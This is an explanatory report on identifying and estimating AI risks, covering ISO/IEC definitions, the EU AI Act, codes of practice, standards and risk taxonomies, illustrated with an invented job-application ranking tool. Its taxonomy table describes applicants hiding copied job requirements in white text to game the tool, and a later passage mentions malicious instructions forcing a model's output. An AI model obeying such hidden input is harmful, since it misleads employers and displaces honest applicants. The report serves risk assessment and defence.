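# Finding and Estimating Risks from AI Systems: Taxonomies, Incident Databases, Scenario Analysis, Bayesian Networks and Influence Diagrams

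## What does it mean to identify and estimate a risk?

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong with a product or system, how likely that is, and how much damage it would do. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have done it for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence came to it later, partly because laws such as the EU AI Act now require it of many of them. Risk identification is the systematic search for hazards and the ways they could lead to harm. Risk estimation then assigns a probability and a severity to each identified harm, in numbers or in words. To identify risks, developers can use taxonomies (ordered classifications of risks), databases of past incidents, and scenario analysis, which traces how events could unfold. To estimate them, they can use Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, which show how uncertain events depend on one another and let people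 calculate with those dependencies. A regulator has to decide whether the result is reliable enough to act on, which depends a good deal on what the developer meant by "risk".

Specialists have never agreed on what "risk" means. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and asked each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly.

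### One example and the words for it

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications. The company trained the tool on past hiring decisions by its customers, who seldom hired people from one group. The tool may have learned this pattern and might, for instance, give low scores to applications with employment gaps, which are more common in that group. A recruiter reads the ranked list from the top and sends rejection letters to the people at the bottom. If the tool has learned the pattern, it leads recruiters to wrongly reject many qualified applicants from the group, probably without anyone noticing.

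The usual definitions for such a case come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, which here is the skewed training data. It defines *harm* as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, which hardly covers a lost job interview. An assessor who kept to that definition could go through the whole procedure for this tool and find nothing to report. The EU AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, so for AI, harm has to include injury to health, or damage to safety, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

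A *risk scenario* describes a sequence of events leading from the hazard to the harm. In the example, the company trains the tool on skewed records, an employer installs it, a qualified member of the group applies, the tool ranks the application too low, the recruiter does not read that far down the list, and the applicant gets a rejection letter.

*Risk* is the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. As an invented example, suppose the fault is present and the exposure is the 2,500 applications a year that one large employer receives from members of the group who deserve an interview. The tool ranks one in ten of these applicants too low, and a recruiter who skims the bottom of the list rescues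 one in five of those. Each applicant's chance of wrongful rejection is then 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, so the employer wrongly rejects about 2,500 × 0.08 = 200 people a year.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it is never zero. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated this with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowing boat and small on a large liner, because the liner is a safeguard.

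AI companies often measure a hazard without estimating the risk it creates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, such as hacking. A dangerous capability is a source of risk, like the skewed records, but the amount of risk also depends on who would misuse it, against whom, and how.

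Businesses commonly use a different definition. ISO 31000, a general guideline for organisations, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the accompanying notes, which allow the effect to be positive, negative or both. (The wording may change, because ISO's *Risk management* page lists a draft third edition that will replace the 2018 text.) Under this definition, risk depends on what the organisation wants to achieve. If the ranking company's objectives are to grow its sales and stay out of court, 200 wrongly rejected people matter only insofar as they sue or scare off customers. If none of them ever learned what happened, the company could report a low risk and be correct by its own definition. The two definitions would be close if the company made fair treatment one of its objectives, but a law that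 protects outsiders cannot depend on that choice, so Guide 51's definition suits it better.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick gave risk analysis the form that most later work has kept. Somebody who asks "what is the risk?" is asking three things. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*): a scenario, its probability, and a measure of its damage. The risk is the whole set of such triplets,

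R = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

Identification supplies the scenario in each triplet, and estimation supplies its likelihood and consequences. Kaplan later recommended starting with a very clear description of the "as planned" scenario, in which everything works. For the ranking tool, that would be a few lines about training, installation, ranking and reading. An analyst can then go through these steps and ask how each could fail.

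Here are three triplets for the tool, again with invented figures. Each probability covers one year, and for simplicity we assume that at most one scenario happens in that year.

| Scenario | Probability | Applicants wrongly rejected | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer uses the tool for a kind of job it was not built for | 0.20 | 50 | 0.26 |
| Skewed training data lower the group's scores at one large employer | 0.05 | 200 | 0.06 |
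| Skewed training data lower the group's scores at every customer | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Kaplan and Garrick wanted to define risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than "probability times consequence", because a rare disaster differs from a frequent nuisance even when the products are equal. All three products in this table are 10, so multiplying probability by damage, as many people would, makes the scenarios equally serious. The last column shows Kaplan and Garrick's alternative, which adds up the probabilities starting from the bottom row. Those sums form a *risk curve* when plotted against the damage. The curve shows a 26% chance of at least 50 wrongful rejections and a 1% chance of 1,000, which an average of 30 a year would not show.

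The numbers in the table also differ in kind. The share of the group's good applications that the tool ranks too low, one in ten, is a *frequency*, which testers could measure by running thousands of applications through the tool and counting. The 5% is the company's confidence, given its evidence, that the training data will cause this trouble at a large employer this year, which will either happen or not. Kaplan and Garrick reserved the word *probability* for such degrees of confidence and defined their scale with a countable example. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. They thought probability exists for situations where data are lacking, and were impatient with the complaint that it is useless there.

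Frequencies can be uncertain too. If the testers believe only that the tool's misranking rate is between one in twenty and one in five, the estimate of 200 wrongful rejections becomes a range from 100 to 400. Kaplan and Garrick therefore ended with a second, fuller definition, in which the risk is a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. A regulator who receives only one curve or one number cannot tell how unsure its makers were.

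### From the first estimate to residual risk

ISO/IEC arrange the work as a loop. The company first lists who will use the tool and who else it affects. Here the users are recruiters, but the harm falls on applicants, who never use the tool. Next the company describes the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a recruiter with 3,000 applications and two days to review them may well reject the bottom half unread, even if the manual advises against it. Then the company looks for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal.

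Once the company has listed the hazards, it estimates their risks. The second row of the table, for example, gives a 5% chance of 200 wrongful rejections. Someone then has to judge whether that risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC bases this judgement on what society currently accepts, with some allowance for cost and for what is achievable. Kaplan and Garrick thought this was the wrong question, because no sensible person accepts a risk for its own sake. In their view, a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks, and even a small risk is unacceptable if a cheap change would reduce it. The company would therefore have to compare its tool with recruiters who read every application themselves and have their own prejudices. The EU AI Act has a similar step. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) interpreted the draft as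 requiring providers, the companies that develop and market AI systems, to reduce remaining risks to an acceptable level.

If the risk is too high, the company reduces it, and ISO/IEC prescribe an order of preference:

1. Change the design, for instance by retraining the tool on corrected data.
2. Add a guard, such as a block on rejection letters until a second recruiter has reread the low-ranked applications.
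3. Inform the users, here with a warning in the manual.

Design comes first because it tends to keep working, while guards can fail and people ignore manuals.

The company then estimates the risk again. Say that retraining lowers the probability from 5% to 1%, and that the second recruiter rescues four in five of the 250 misranked applicants, where the first rescued one in five. The residual risk is a 1% chance of 50 wrongful rejections. The company also needs to check whether these changes create new risks, since ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk can create another. A tool that no longer uses employment gaps may rely more on another feature, such as the applicant's school, and put a different group at a disadvantage. The company repeats the process until it judges the remaining risk tolerable.

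### Where the five techniques fit

The standard catalogue of methods for this loop is IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), which groups more than forty techniques by the task they serve. It lists taxonomies and scenario analysis under identifying risk, and Bayesian networks and influence diagrams under consequences and likelihood. Incident databases have no entry of their own, but the identical Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), lists records of past losses, injuries and complaints as typical data for an assessment.

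| Technique | Step in the loop | Input | Output | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Identify | A classification of known risks and a description of the tool | A list of hazards and harms to check | Which kinds of harm has nobody looked at yet? |
| Incident database | Identify | Reports of harm from earlier AI systems | Cases that resemble the tool | Has a tool like this already harmed someone, and how? |
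| Scenario analysis | Identify | The tool, its users and its surroundings | Step-by-step risk scenarios | How could harm come about that has never happened before? |
| Bayesian network | Estimate | Scenarios, with a probability for each event given its causes | The probability of the harm | How likely is wrongful rejection, given what the company knows? |
| Influence diagram | Estimate, and compare ways to reduce the risk | A Bayesian network, the available decisions and the value placed on each outcome | The decision with the best expected outcome | Should the company retrain the tool or pay for a second reader? |

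According to Standards Malaysia, the techniques in the catalogue work best on moderately complex problems about which some information exists. For very new and complex problems, it warns that conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful" and advises combining several techniques to gain a partial understanding. A tool that ranks job applications probably falls in the moderate range, but the most capable AI models may not. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) selects ten techniques from the same catalogue for developers of such models, including scenario analysis and taxonomies, but concludes that these would not be enough for catastrophic risks.

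### Unlisted risks and unranked lists

People can estimate only the risks they have identified. If nobody at the company has thought of the employment gaps, the first column will have no scenario for them, and nobody will estimate a probability or a number of victims. The final total will then be too low, even though it looks as precise as a complete one.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite but any analysis is finite, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but gave two answers. First, every alternative to nuclear power has unlisted scenarios too, so having them cannot by itself count against reactors. Second, an analyst can add a row called "other" to the table and estimate its probability. They argued that there is always some evidence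 for this estimate, because no scenario of that kind has happened yet, or it would already be on the list.

Both answers are weaker for a new AI system than for a reactor. Recruiters have read applications by hand for generations, and most of the ways that goes wrong are familiar, so the "other" row is plausibly larger for the tool than for the alternative. The evidence for that row is also thin. Suppose 20 employers have each used the tool for a year without an unforeseen harm. Even if such harms struck one employer in seven every year, a record this clean would turn up about one time in twenty. Some harms may also have gone unnoticed, since rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. The "other" row is still worth including, because the company then has to acknowledge that its list is incomplete. But the row doesn't identify anything a designer could fix, and there is no obvious way to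 fill in the damage column for an event that nobody has described.

The opposite failure is a long list of risks with no estimates. Without the numbers in the table of three scenarios, a company that can make only one repair this quarter could not tell where to start. Estimates in words are enough for a rough order. The Hoover Institution's account of risk analysis describes qualitative results as adjectives, such as a "small" risk or one "bigger than" another. Murray and colleagues argue for numbers because a forecast that harm will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, and because a regulator can set a limit only on something countable. Their example is American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

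With numbers, the ranking company can choose which measure to take first. Its three scenarios together imply an average of 30 wrongful rejections a year. Two of them start from the same training data, so retraining that cuts both probabilities by four fifths would bring the average down to 14. A contract that bans unsuitable uses would only bring it down to 20, even if every customer obeyed it, so retraining comes first. If the company had estimated the two training-data probabilities at a tenth of their values, the contract would come first, because it would prevent ten wrongful rejections a year and retraining would prevent fewer than two.

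## What does the law ask developers to do?

The ranking company could do this arithmetic voluntarily, but EU law will soon require some version of it. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places strict duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, including tools that screen job applications. Another part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and include those behind chatbots. Both sets of rules require companies to find and estimate risks, but leave them a lot of freedom in how they do it.

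### Article 9, step by step

The duties for high-risk systems are in Article 9. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. A provider has to set up a risk management system, document it, and keep reviewing it for as long as the AI system exists. The work has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its *intended purpose*.
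2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Our company might describe its tool as an aid for recruiters who read every application. If recruiters then reject the bottom half of the list unread, that is foreseeable misuse, which the second step covers.

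Read literally, the first two steps are inconsistent. Providers have to identify only the risks of intended use, but they have to estimate the risks of misuse as well. They can't estimate a risk they haven't identified, so they have to look for risks of misuse from the start.

The third step covers risks discovered after the sale. Suppose the company asks its customers every year whom they interviewed, and finds that applicants over 55 hardly ever appear. The company now has to evaluate this risk, even though nobody had listed it earlier. Schuett pointed out that this step also covers unforeseeable misuse, provided the company has data showing that it happens.

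The measures in the fourth step follow Guide 51's order of preference, except that the last one can include training as well as information. After these measures are applied, the remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. In the earlier table, skewed training data caused an average of 20 wrongful rejections a year, and use for unsuitable jobs caused 10. A company might accept either figure by itself but find the total of 30 too high.

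Article 9 does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk or specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later. Schuett suggested interpreting the word in light of the Act's purpose, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but acknowledged that nobody has settled how fair a system must be. On Schuett's reading, a provider that cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level must stop developing and selling the system.

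Providers must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. The ranking company could decide, for example, that the tool may rank at most 5% of the group's qualified applicants too low. With the invented rate of one in ten, the tool would fail. Such a test measures only a frequency, so the company could not tell from a pass how many people the tool will harm.

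### What changed after the 2021 proposal

Schuett analysed the Commission's April 2021 proposal and the amendments that member states were discussing in 2022. The final text has the same structure, but several passages differ.

| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to look for | "Known and foreseeable" risks of the system | Known and "reasonably" foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
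| Risks outside the provider's influence | No explicit exclusion | Excluded, unless design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce them |
| Reducing risk by design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible |
| Telling users about residual risks | An explicit duty in Article 9 | No separate duty in Article 9, only a reference to the Act's general rules on information for users |
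| Test metrics | "Preliminarily" defined | "Prior" defined |
| People who need special attention | Children | People under 18 and other vulnerable groups |

Most of these changes narrow the duty. The exclusion in the second row probably matters most. When the member states had only suggested this amendment, Schuett warned that it would limit the risks for which providers are responsible. If an employer tells its recruiters to ignore the ranking and reject everyone from a certain neighbourhood, the ranking company can do little about it through design or a better manual, so Article 9 does not require it to try. The exclusion shouldn't shorten the search for risks, though, because a company can tell whether it could reduce a risk only after it has found the risk and worked out how the harm comes about.

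The change from "possible" to "technically feasible" may be only a small concession to industry. The new wording does not mention cost, so retraining the tool on corrected data is technically feasible even if it is expensive.

The change to the test metrics makes the rule stricter, if anything. Schuett took "preliminarily defined" to mean that metrics are provisional, because there were no best practices yet and companies would have to revise their metrics. "Prior defined" means that the company has to choose its threshold before the test. It cannot run the test, see that the tool misranks 10% of qualified applicants, and then set the limit at 12%.

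### What counts as known or foreseeable

The 2021 proposal did not name a technique for finding or estimating risks, so Schuett concluded that providers have to use existing ones, such as the five introduced above. The final text does not name any either, so this conclusion still holds.

The Act also leaves "known" and "foreseeable" undefined. Schuett proposed to call a risk *known* if the harm has already occurred somewhere or is certain to occur. The standard is what the company could find out with reasonable effort, because otherwise the companies that looked least would have the fewest duties. A risk would therefore be known if a public incident database has a relevant entry, or if an incident received wide press coverage. If such a database describes another firm's hiring tool that marked people down for gaps in their employment, our company cannot claim it had never heard of the problem.

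Schuett proposes that a risk is *foreseeable* if it has not yet caused harm but somebody could already identify it. Providers need to know when they have searched enough for such risks, but if they are allowed to stop too early, a provider could cause serious harm and then excuse itself by saying that nobody saw it coming. Schuett's rule of thumb is that the effort should grow with the potential impact, so it should be extremely hard for a provider to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

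This seems sensible but partly circular, since a company can't adjust its effort to the impact of a risk it hasn't found yet. It can instead estimate how much harm a system of this kind could do. A ranking tool used at one small firm can wrong a few dozen people a year, but the same tool used at every large employer in a country could shut people out of an occupation. In the second case, the provider should search much harder, whatever risks it has found so far. The rule also doesn't specify how many hours or experts would be enough in either case.

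These definitions are one lawyer's reading of a draft and do not bind courts or authorities. Lawmakers later added the word "reasonably", which fits the rule of thumb quite well but also makes it easier for a company to argue that its search was thorough enough.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale risks that are specific to such models. The *Code of Practice* (2025) from the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, describes one way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

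The Code divides the work into numbered "Measures". Take a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

- **Measure 2.1, identification.** The company compiles a list of risks the model could create, starting from the types of risk in an appendix to the Code, and works out which of them are systemic. Attacks on computer networks would be on the list.
- **Measure 2.2, scenarios.** For each systemic risk, the company writes risk scenarios. In one of them, a criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, breaks in and locks the patient records. The company decides how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be.
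- **Measure 3.1, information from outside the model.** The company collects evidence that doesn't depend on its own model. Possible sources include research literature, expert interviews, forecasts and incident databases, which in this case might show how past attackers got into hospitals.
- **Measure 3.3, modelling.** The company works out how the steps of each scenario could lead to harm. It has to use methods that are at least state of the art, but the Code does not say which methods those are.
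- **Measure 3.4, estimation.** The company estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

The Code also includes tests of the model itself (Measure 3.2) and monitoring after release (Measure 3.5). For the hospital scenario, testers might measure how often the model finds a usable flaw. Like any measure of capability, that result is only one input to the estimate.

Under Measure 3.4, companies may give their estimates as numbers, bands or words. One company might call the risk to hospitals "moderate". A second might call the harm "unlikely" and its impact "high". A third might put the probability at 1–5% a year and the damage at €10–100 million. The third estimate is the easiest to check, but it is still very wide: multiplying the lower ends gives an average loss of €0.1 million a year, and multiplying the upper ends gives €5 million, fifty times as much. A regulator would have trouble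 telling which of the three models is the most dangerous, or whether the companies disagree at all. (Whether any of these formats can support a regulator's decision is a question for the end of this report.)

Signatories also write their own criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable, and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. Before they put a model on the market, they must send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks, although smaller companies may include less detail. The ranking company also has to document its risk management, but it generally has to hand over the documents only if an authority asks for them.

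According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act, also notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not give companies a presumption of conformity.

### A standard that leaves the limit open

A *presumption of conformity* means that authorities assume a company obeys the law if it follows an official technical standard. The company can use its own method instead, but then it has to explain why that method is good enough. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for high-risk AI systems. They published their draft on risk management, prEN 18228, as *AI Risk Management* (2026).

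CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It carries a warning that it is not yet a European standard and may change without notice. A provider that follows it therefore gets no presumption of conformity. That requires the national bodies to adopt a final version and the Commission to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The draft follows the tradition of product safety. It defines risk in the same way as Guide 51 and takes some other definitions from standards for medical devices. The analysis follows a chain with four links, which look like this for the ranking tool:

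| Link | In the example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The company trained the tool on skewed hiring records |
| Risk scenario | The tool learns the pattern, an employer installs it, and it ranks a qualified applicant too low |
| Hazardous situation | The application is near the bottom of a list that a hurried recruiter is about to cut in half |
| Harm | The applicant gets a rejection letter |

This report uses "risk scenario" for the whole sequence from hazard to harm, while the draft has a separate link for the *hazardous situation*, the point at which someone is exposed to the hazard. The extra link is useful because it separates the chance that a qualified application ends up near the bottom (0.10 in the invented example) from the chance that harm follows once it is there (0.80). Retraining the tool lowers the first probability, and adding a second reader lowers the second.

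CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It contains a procedure for setting the criteria, with an annex on fundamental rights. Two companies could follow that procedure and sell identical tools for ranking job applicants, one with a limit of 5 wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants and the other with a limit of 50. There is a fair argument for leaving the levels open, because one standard has to cover hiring tools, medical software and border control, and no single number would suit them all. But an authority that thinks 50 is too many will have to defend its own figure, because neither the Act nor the standard gives one.

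The draft probably won't push companies towards newer methods of estimation either. Providers must take account of the "state of the art", which CEN-CENELEC define as currently accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Few AI companies could say today that Bayesian networks are accepted good practice in their field. Other standards or laws may still require a specific method for a particular kind of system.

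### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). The EU explains in the recitals that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

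| Who | What | From |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | Article 9 and the other high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers of AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Providers of general-purpose models | Duties under the Act | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of general-purpose models | Possible fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 |

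If the ranking company sells its tool before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk duties will not apply to the tool, even for copies sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If regulators treated retraining as a significant change, a company that corrected its skewed data and retrained its tool would take on all the duties of Article 9, while a competitor that left its data alone would have none of them.

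Enforcement has already begun for general-purpose models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties had applied for a year before the Commission could investigate providers, order changes or impose fines. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, so it does not have to rely on the company's own risk estimate.

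The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, says companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess that risk.

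Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that national authorities handle AI systems in their own countries, so the AI Office will not supervise most high-risk systems. The ranking company will therefore probably have to explain its estimates to a national authority, which may have less technical expertise than the AI Office.

### Rules outside the EU

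In the United States, the best-known general guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards institute. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The framework has four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (describe the system and the people it affects), *measure* (assess likelihood and impact) and *manage* (respond to the risks). Developers mostly identify risks under *map* and estimate them under *measure*. The measurements can be in numbers or words, as under the Code of Practice. A separate profile covers generative AI.

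ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management, is also voluntary. Irigoyen and colleagues group it with the "certifiable" standards, but it is titled as guidance, and companies can instead be certified against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In 2022 Schuett suggested that providers could use ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework as rough guides until the European standards arrived, and expected them to be similar. CEN-CENELEC's draft turned out to differ in one important respect. It is explicitly not meant for risks that organisations themselves face, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, which defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives.

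California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies only to large developers of the most capable models, who must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce *catastrophic* risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments. The ranking company would have no duties under this law.

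Like the European rules, SB 53 lets the developer choose the technique, but it is more precise about severity. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The law is less precise about probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer that puts the chance of such an attack at one in 10,000 a year still has to decide whether that is material.

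## How does a taxonomy help to find risks?

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies where a developer should start looking for risks. The easiest place to start is a taxonomy of risks, hazards or harms that other people have already thought of. Assessors take one category at a time and ask how this system, in this use, could cause that kind of risk, hazard or harm. If they find a way, they write a risk scenario; otherwise, they write down why not before moving on to the next category.

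The table below does this for the ranking tool, using invented answers. The table's five categories come from *The AI risk repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), which describes a large public collection of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Category | How could the ranking tool cause it? | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | It may give low scores to applications with employment gaps | Scenario: a qualified applicant spent four years raising children, the tool ranks the application too low, and the recruiter never reads it |
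| Loss of privacy | It stores applications to many employers in one place | Scenario: a fault lets an employer search the whole store, the employer finds that one of its own staff is looking for a new job, and dismisses them |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | Applicants write the text that the tool reads | Scenario: some applicants hide copied job requirements in white letters, rise to the top, and push honest applicants below the point where the recruiter stops reading |
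| Overreliance | Recruiters may trust the ranking too much | Scenario: a recruiter rejects the bottom half of the list unread |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Nobody found a way | Excluded: the tool returns only a score and cannot write instructions or code. Reopen if the company adds a chatbot |

The company's earlier list of three scenarios contained nothing about privacy or security, probably because it grew out of one worry about the training data. The reason for the exclusion in the last row is that the tool returns only a score. An inspector can check this, and the company's engineers can see when it stops being true, so it is a better reason than "not relevant", which nobody could check.

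### What a taxonomy sorts

Taxonomies sort different things, and this affects what an assessor notices. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues sort harms into nine types, such as physical, psychological and financial harm, and divide these into 69 specific harms. They chose harms partly so that the classification would not depend on any particular technology. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* starts from the features of the system. One layer covers the data, the model and the other hardware and software, and a second covers the system's contact with its surroundings, including the people who supervise it.

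Other taxonomies sort causes or the people involved. Abercrombie and colleagues mention one that Sony researchers made for speech-generating AI, which separates those affected by a harm from those responsible for it.

| What the taxonomy sorts | A possible category | A question about the ranking tool | What an assessor could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Human mistakes before release | Did anyone check the hiring records before training? | Harm from a tool that works exactly as planned |
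| Harms | Psychological harm | What does a year of unexplained rejections do to an applicant? | A weakness that nobody has exploited yet |
| Affected people | People who never use the tool | How would a rejected applicant find out about a mistake? | Small faults that affect everyone |
| System features | Training data | Which employers and years do the records cover? | Effects on a whole profession or region |

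Engineers will probably find the last row easiest, since they know the parts of their system. But an engineer who goes through the tool part by part may never think about the applicant, who isn't one of those parts. A company therefore gains more from two taxonomies that sort different things than from two long ones that sort the same things.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Weidinger and colleagues published an influential taxonomy of the risks of language models in 2021 and revised it in 2022. The revision had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards (such as leaked private data), misinformation, malicious uses, harms from how people interact with the models, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Many other taxonomies followed, often with different names for the same risk or the same name for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model should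 not leak its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance.

Slattery and colleagues set out to collect and merge these taxonomies. In April 2024 they searched a database of academic articles and seven preprint servers. These searches, along with reference lists and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers read titles and abstracts in an order chosen by software that learned from their decisions, and stopped after 7,945 documents, when the software was no longer turning up relevant ones. They nearly missed an essential source this way. The software had put one of the four key papers they already knew of several thousand places further down the queue. A second model placed it among the first two.

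The reviewers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested more, which brought the total to 74 by December 2025. The team copied the description of each risk word for word from these documents, which produced 1,725 entries. There are far fewer than 1,725 different risks, because many entries must describe the same one. Most of the documents discuss discrimination, for example.

To sort the entries, the team tried to fit the risks into an existing taxonomy, changed the categories where the risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories needed no more changes. They built two taxonomies this way because some documents classified causes, others classified hazards and harms, and no single scheme could cover both.

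The *causal taxonomy* grew out of Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways an AI system could become dangerous. It has three questions, each with an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases:

- **Who or what causes the risk?** The documents blame AI systems in 42% of the risks and human decisions in 38%.
- **Is it intentional?** They present 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional.
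- **When does it occur?** They place 62% after release and 13% before.

These percentages measure what authors have written about, not how often harm has come from mistakes made before or after release. The questions can also be hard to answer, as the employment-gap scenario shows. The company chose the records, the tool learned the pattern, and the recruiter stopped reading, so "other" is the best answer to the first question. Timing is hard to classify too, because the error enters during training but the harm happens after the sale.

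The *domain taxonomy* started from the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' list, the most cited of its day. The entries that most often didn't fit concerned failures of the AI system itself, attacks on its security, and competition or weak governance. A company relying on that list would have had no obvious place for these risks. The final domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains. The two largest domains, with six subdomains each, cover wider effects on society, the economy and the environment, and failures and limits of the AI systems themselves. The other five cover discrimination and toxic content, breaches of privacy and security, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and how people rely on AI.

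The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. In the preprint of *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues reported how many of the 65 documents they had by then covered each subdomain. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of them, overreliance in 32%, and unequal performance across groups in 17%. If the ranking company had picked one of these documents at random as its checklist, there would have been about a five in six chance that the list left out unequal performance across groups.

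That overstates the danger somewhat. The coders put each risk into a single subdomain, so a document that discussed biased hiring under "discrimination" might not count as covering unequal performance. Some documents were also meant to be narrow. But the figures also understate the gaps in one way, because the team built its 24 subdomains from the same documents it then measured. A risk that none of those documents mentions does not count as a gap.

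### From a category to a question

A category such as "unequal performance across groups" is much less specific than a problem with employment gaps. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues object that taxonomies give little guidance on which risks matter for a particular use. For example, if a foundation model (a general-purpose model that companies build into their own products) invents facts, that may be a serious problem in a summary of search results but harmless in a brainstorming session for a novel.

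Their solution is a set of questionnaires. They took five risks from a taxonomy by IBM, where they work, and asked five specialists, one of them a co-author, under what conditions each risk might arise. The specialists listed fourteen conditions. For example, a malicious user who can send instructions to the model may force it to produce unexpected output. The team turned the conditions into questions and assigned each question to the stage at which someone could answer it. A product owner answers questions when defining the use, and data scientists answer them when the company acquires the model and again when they build it into the product.

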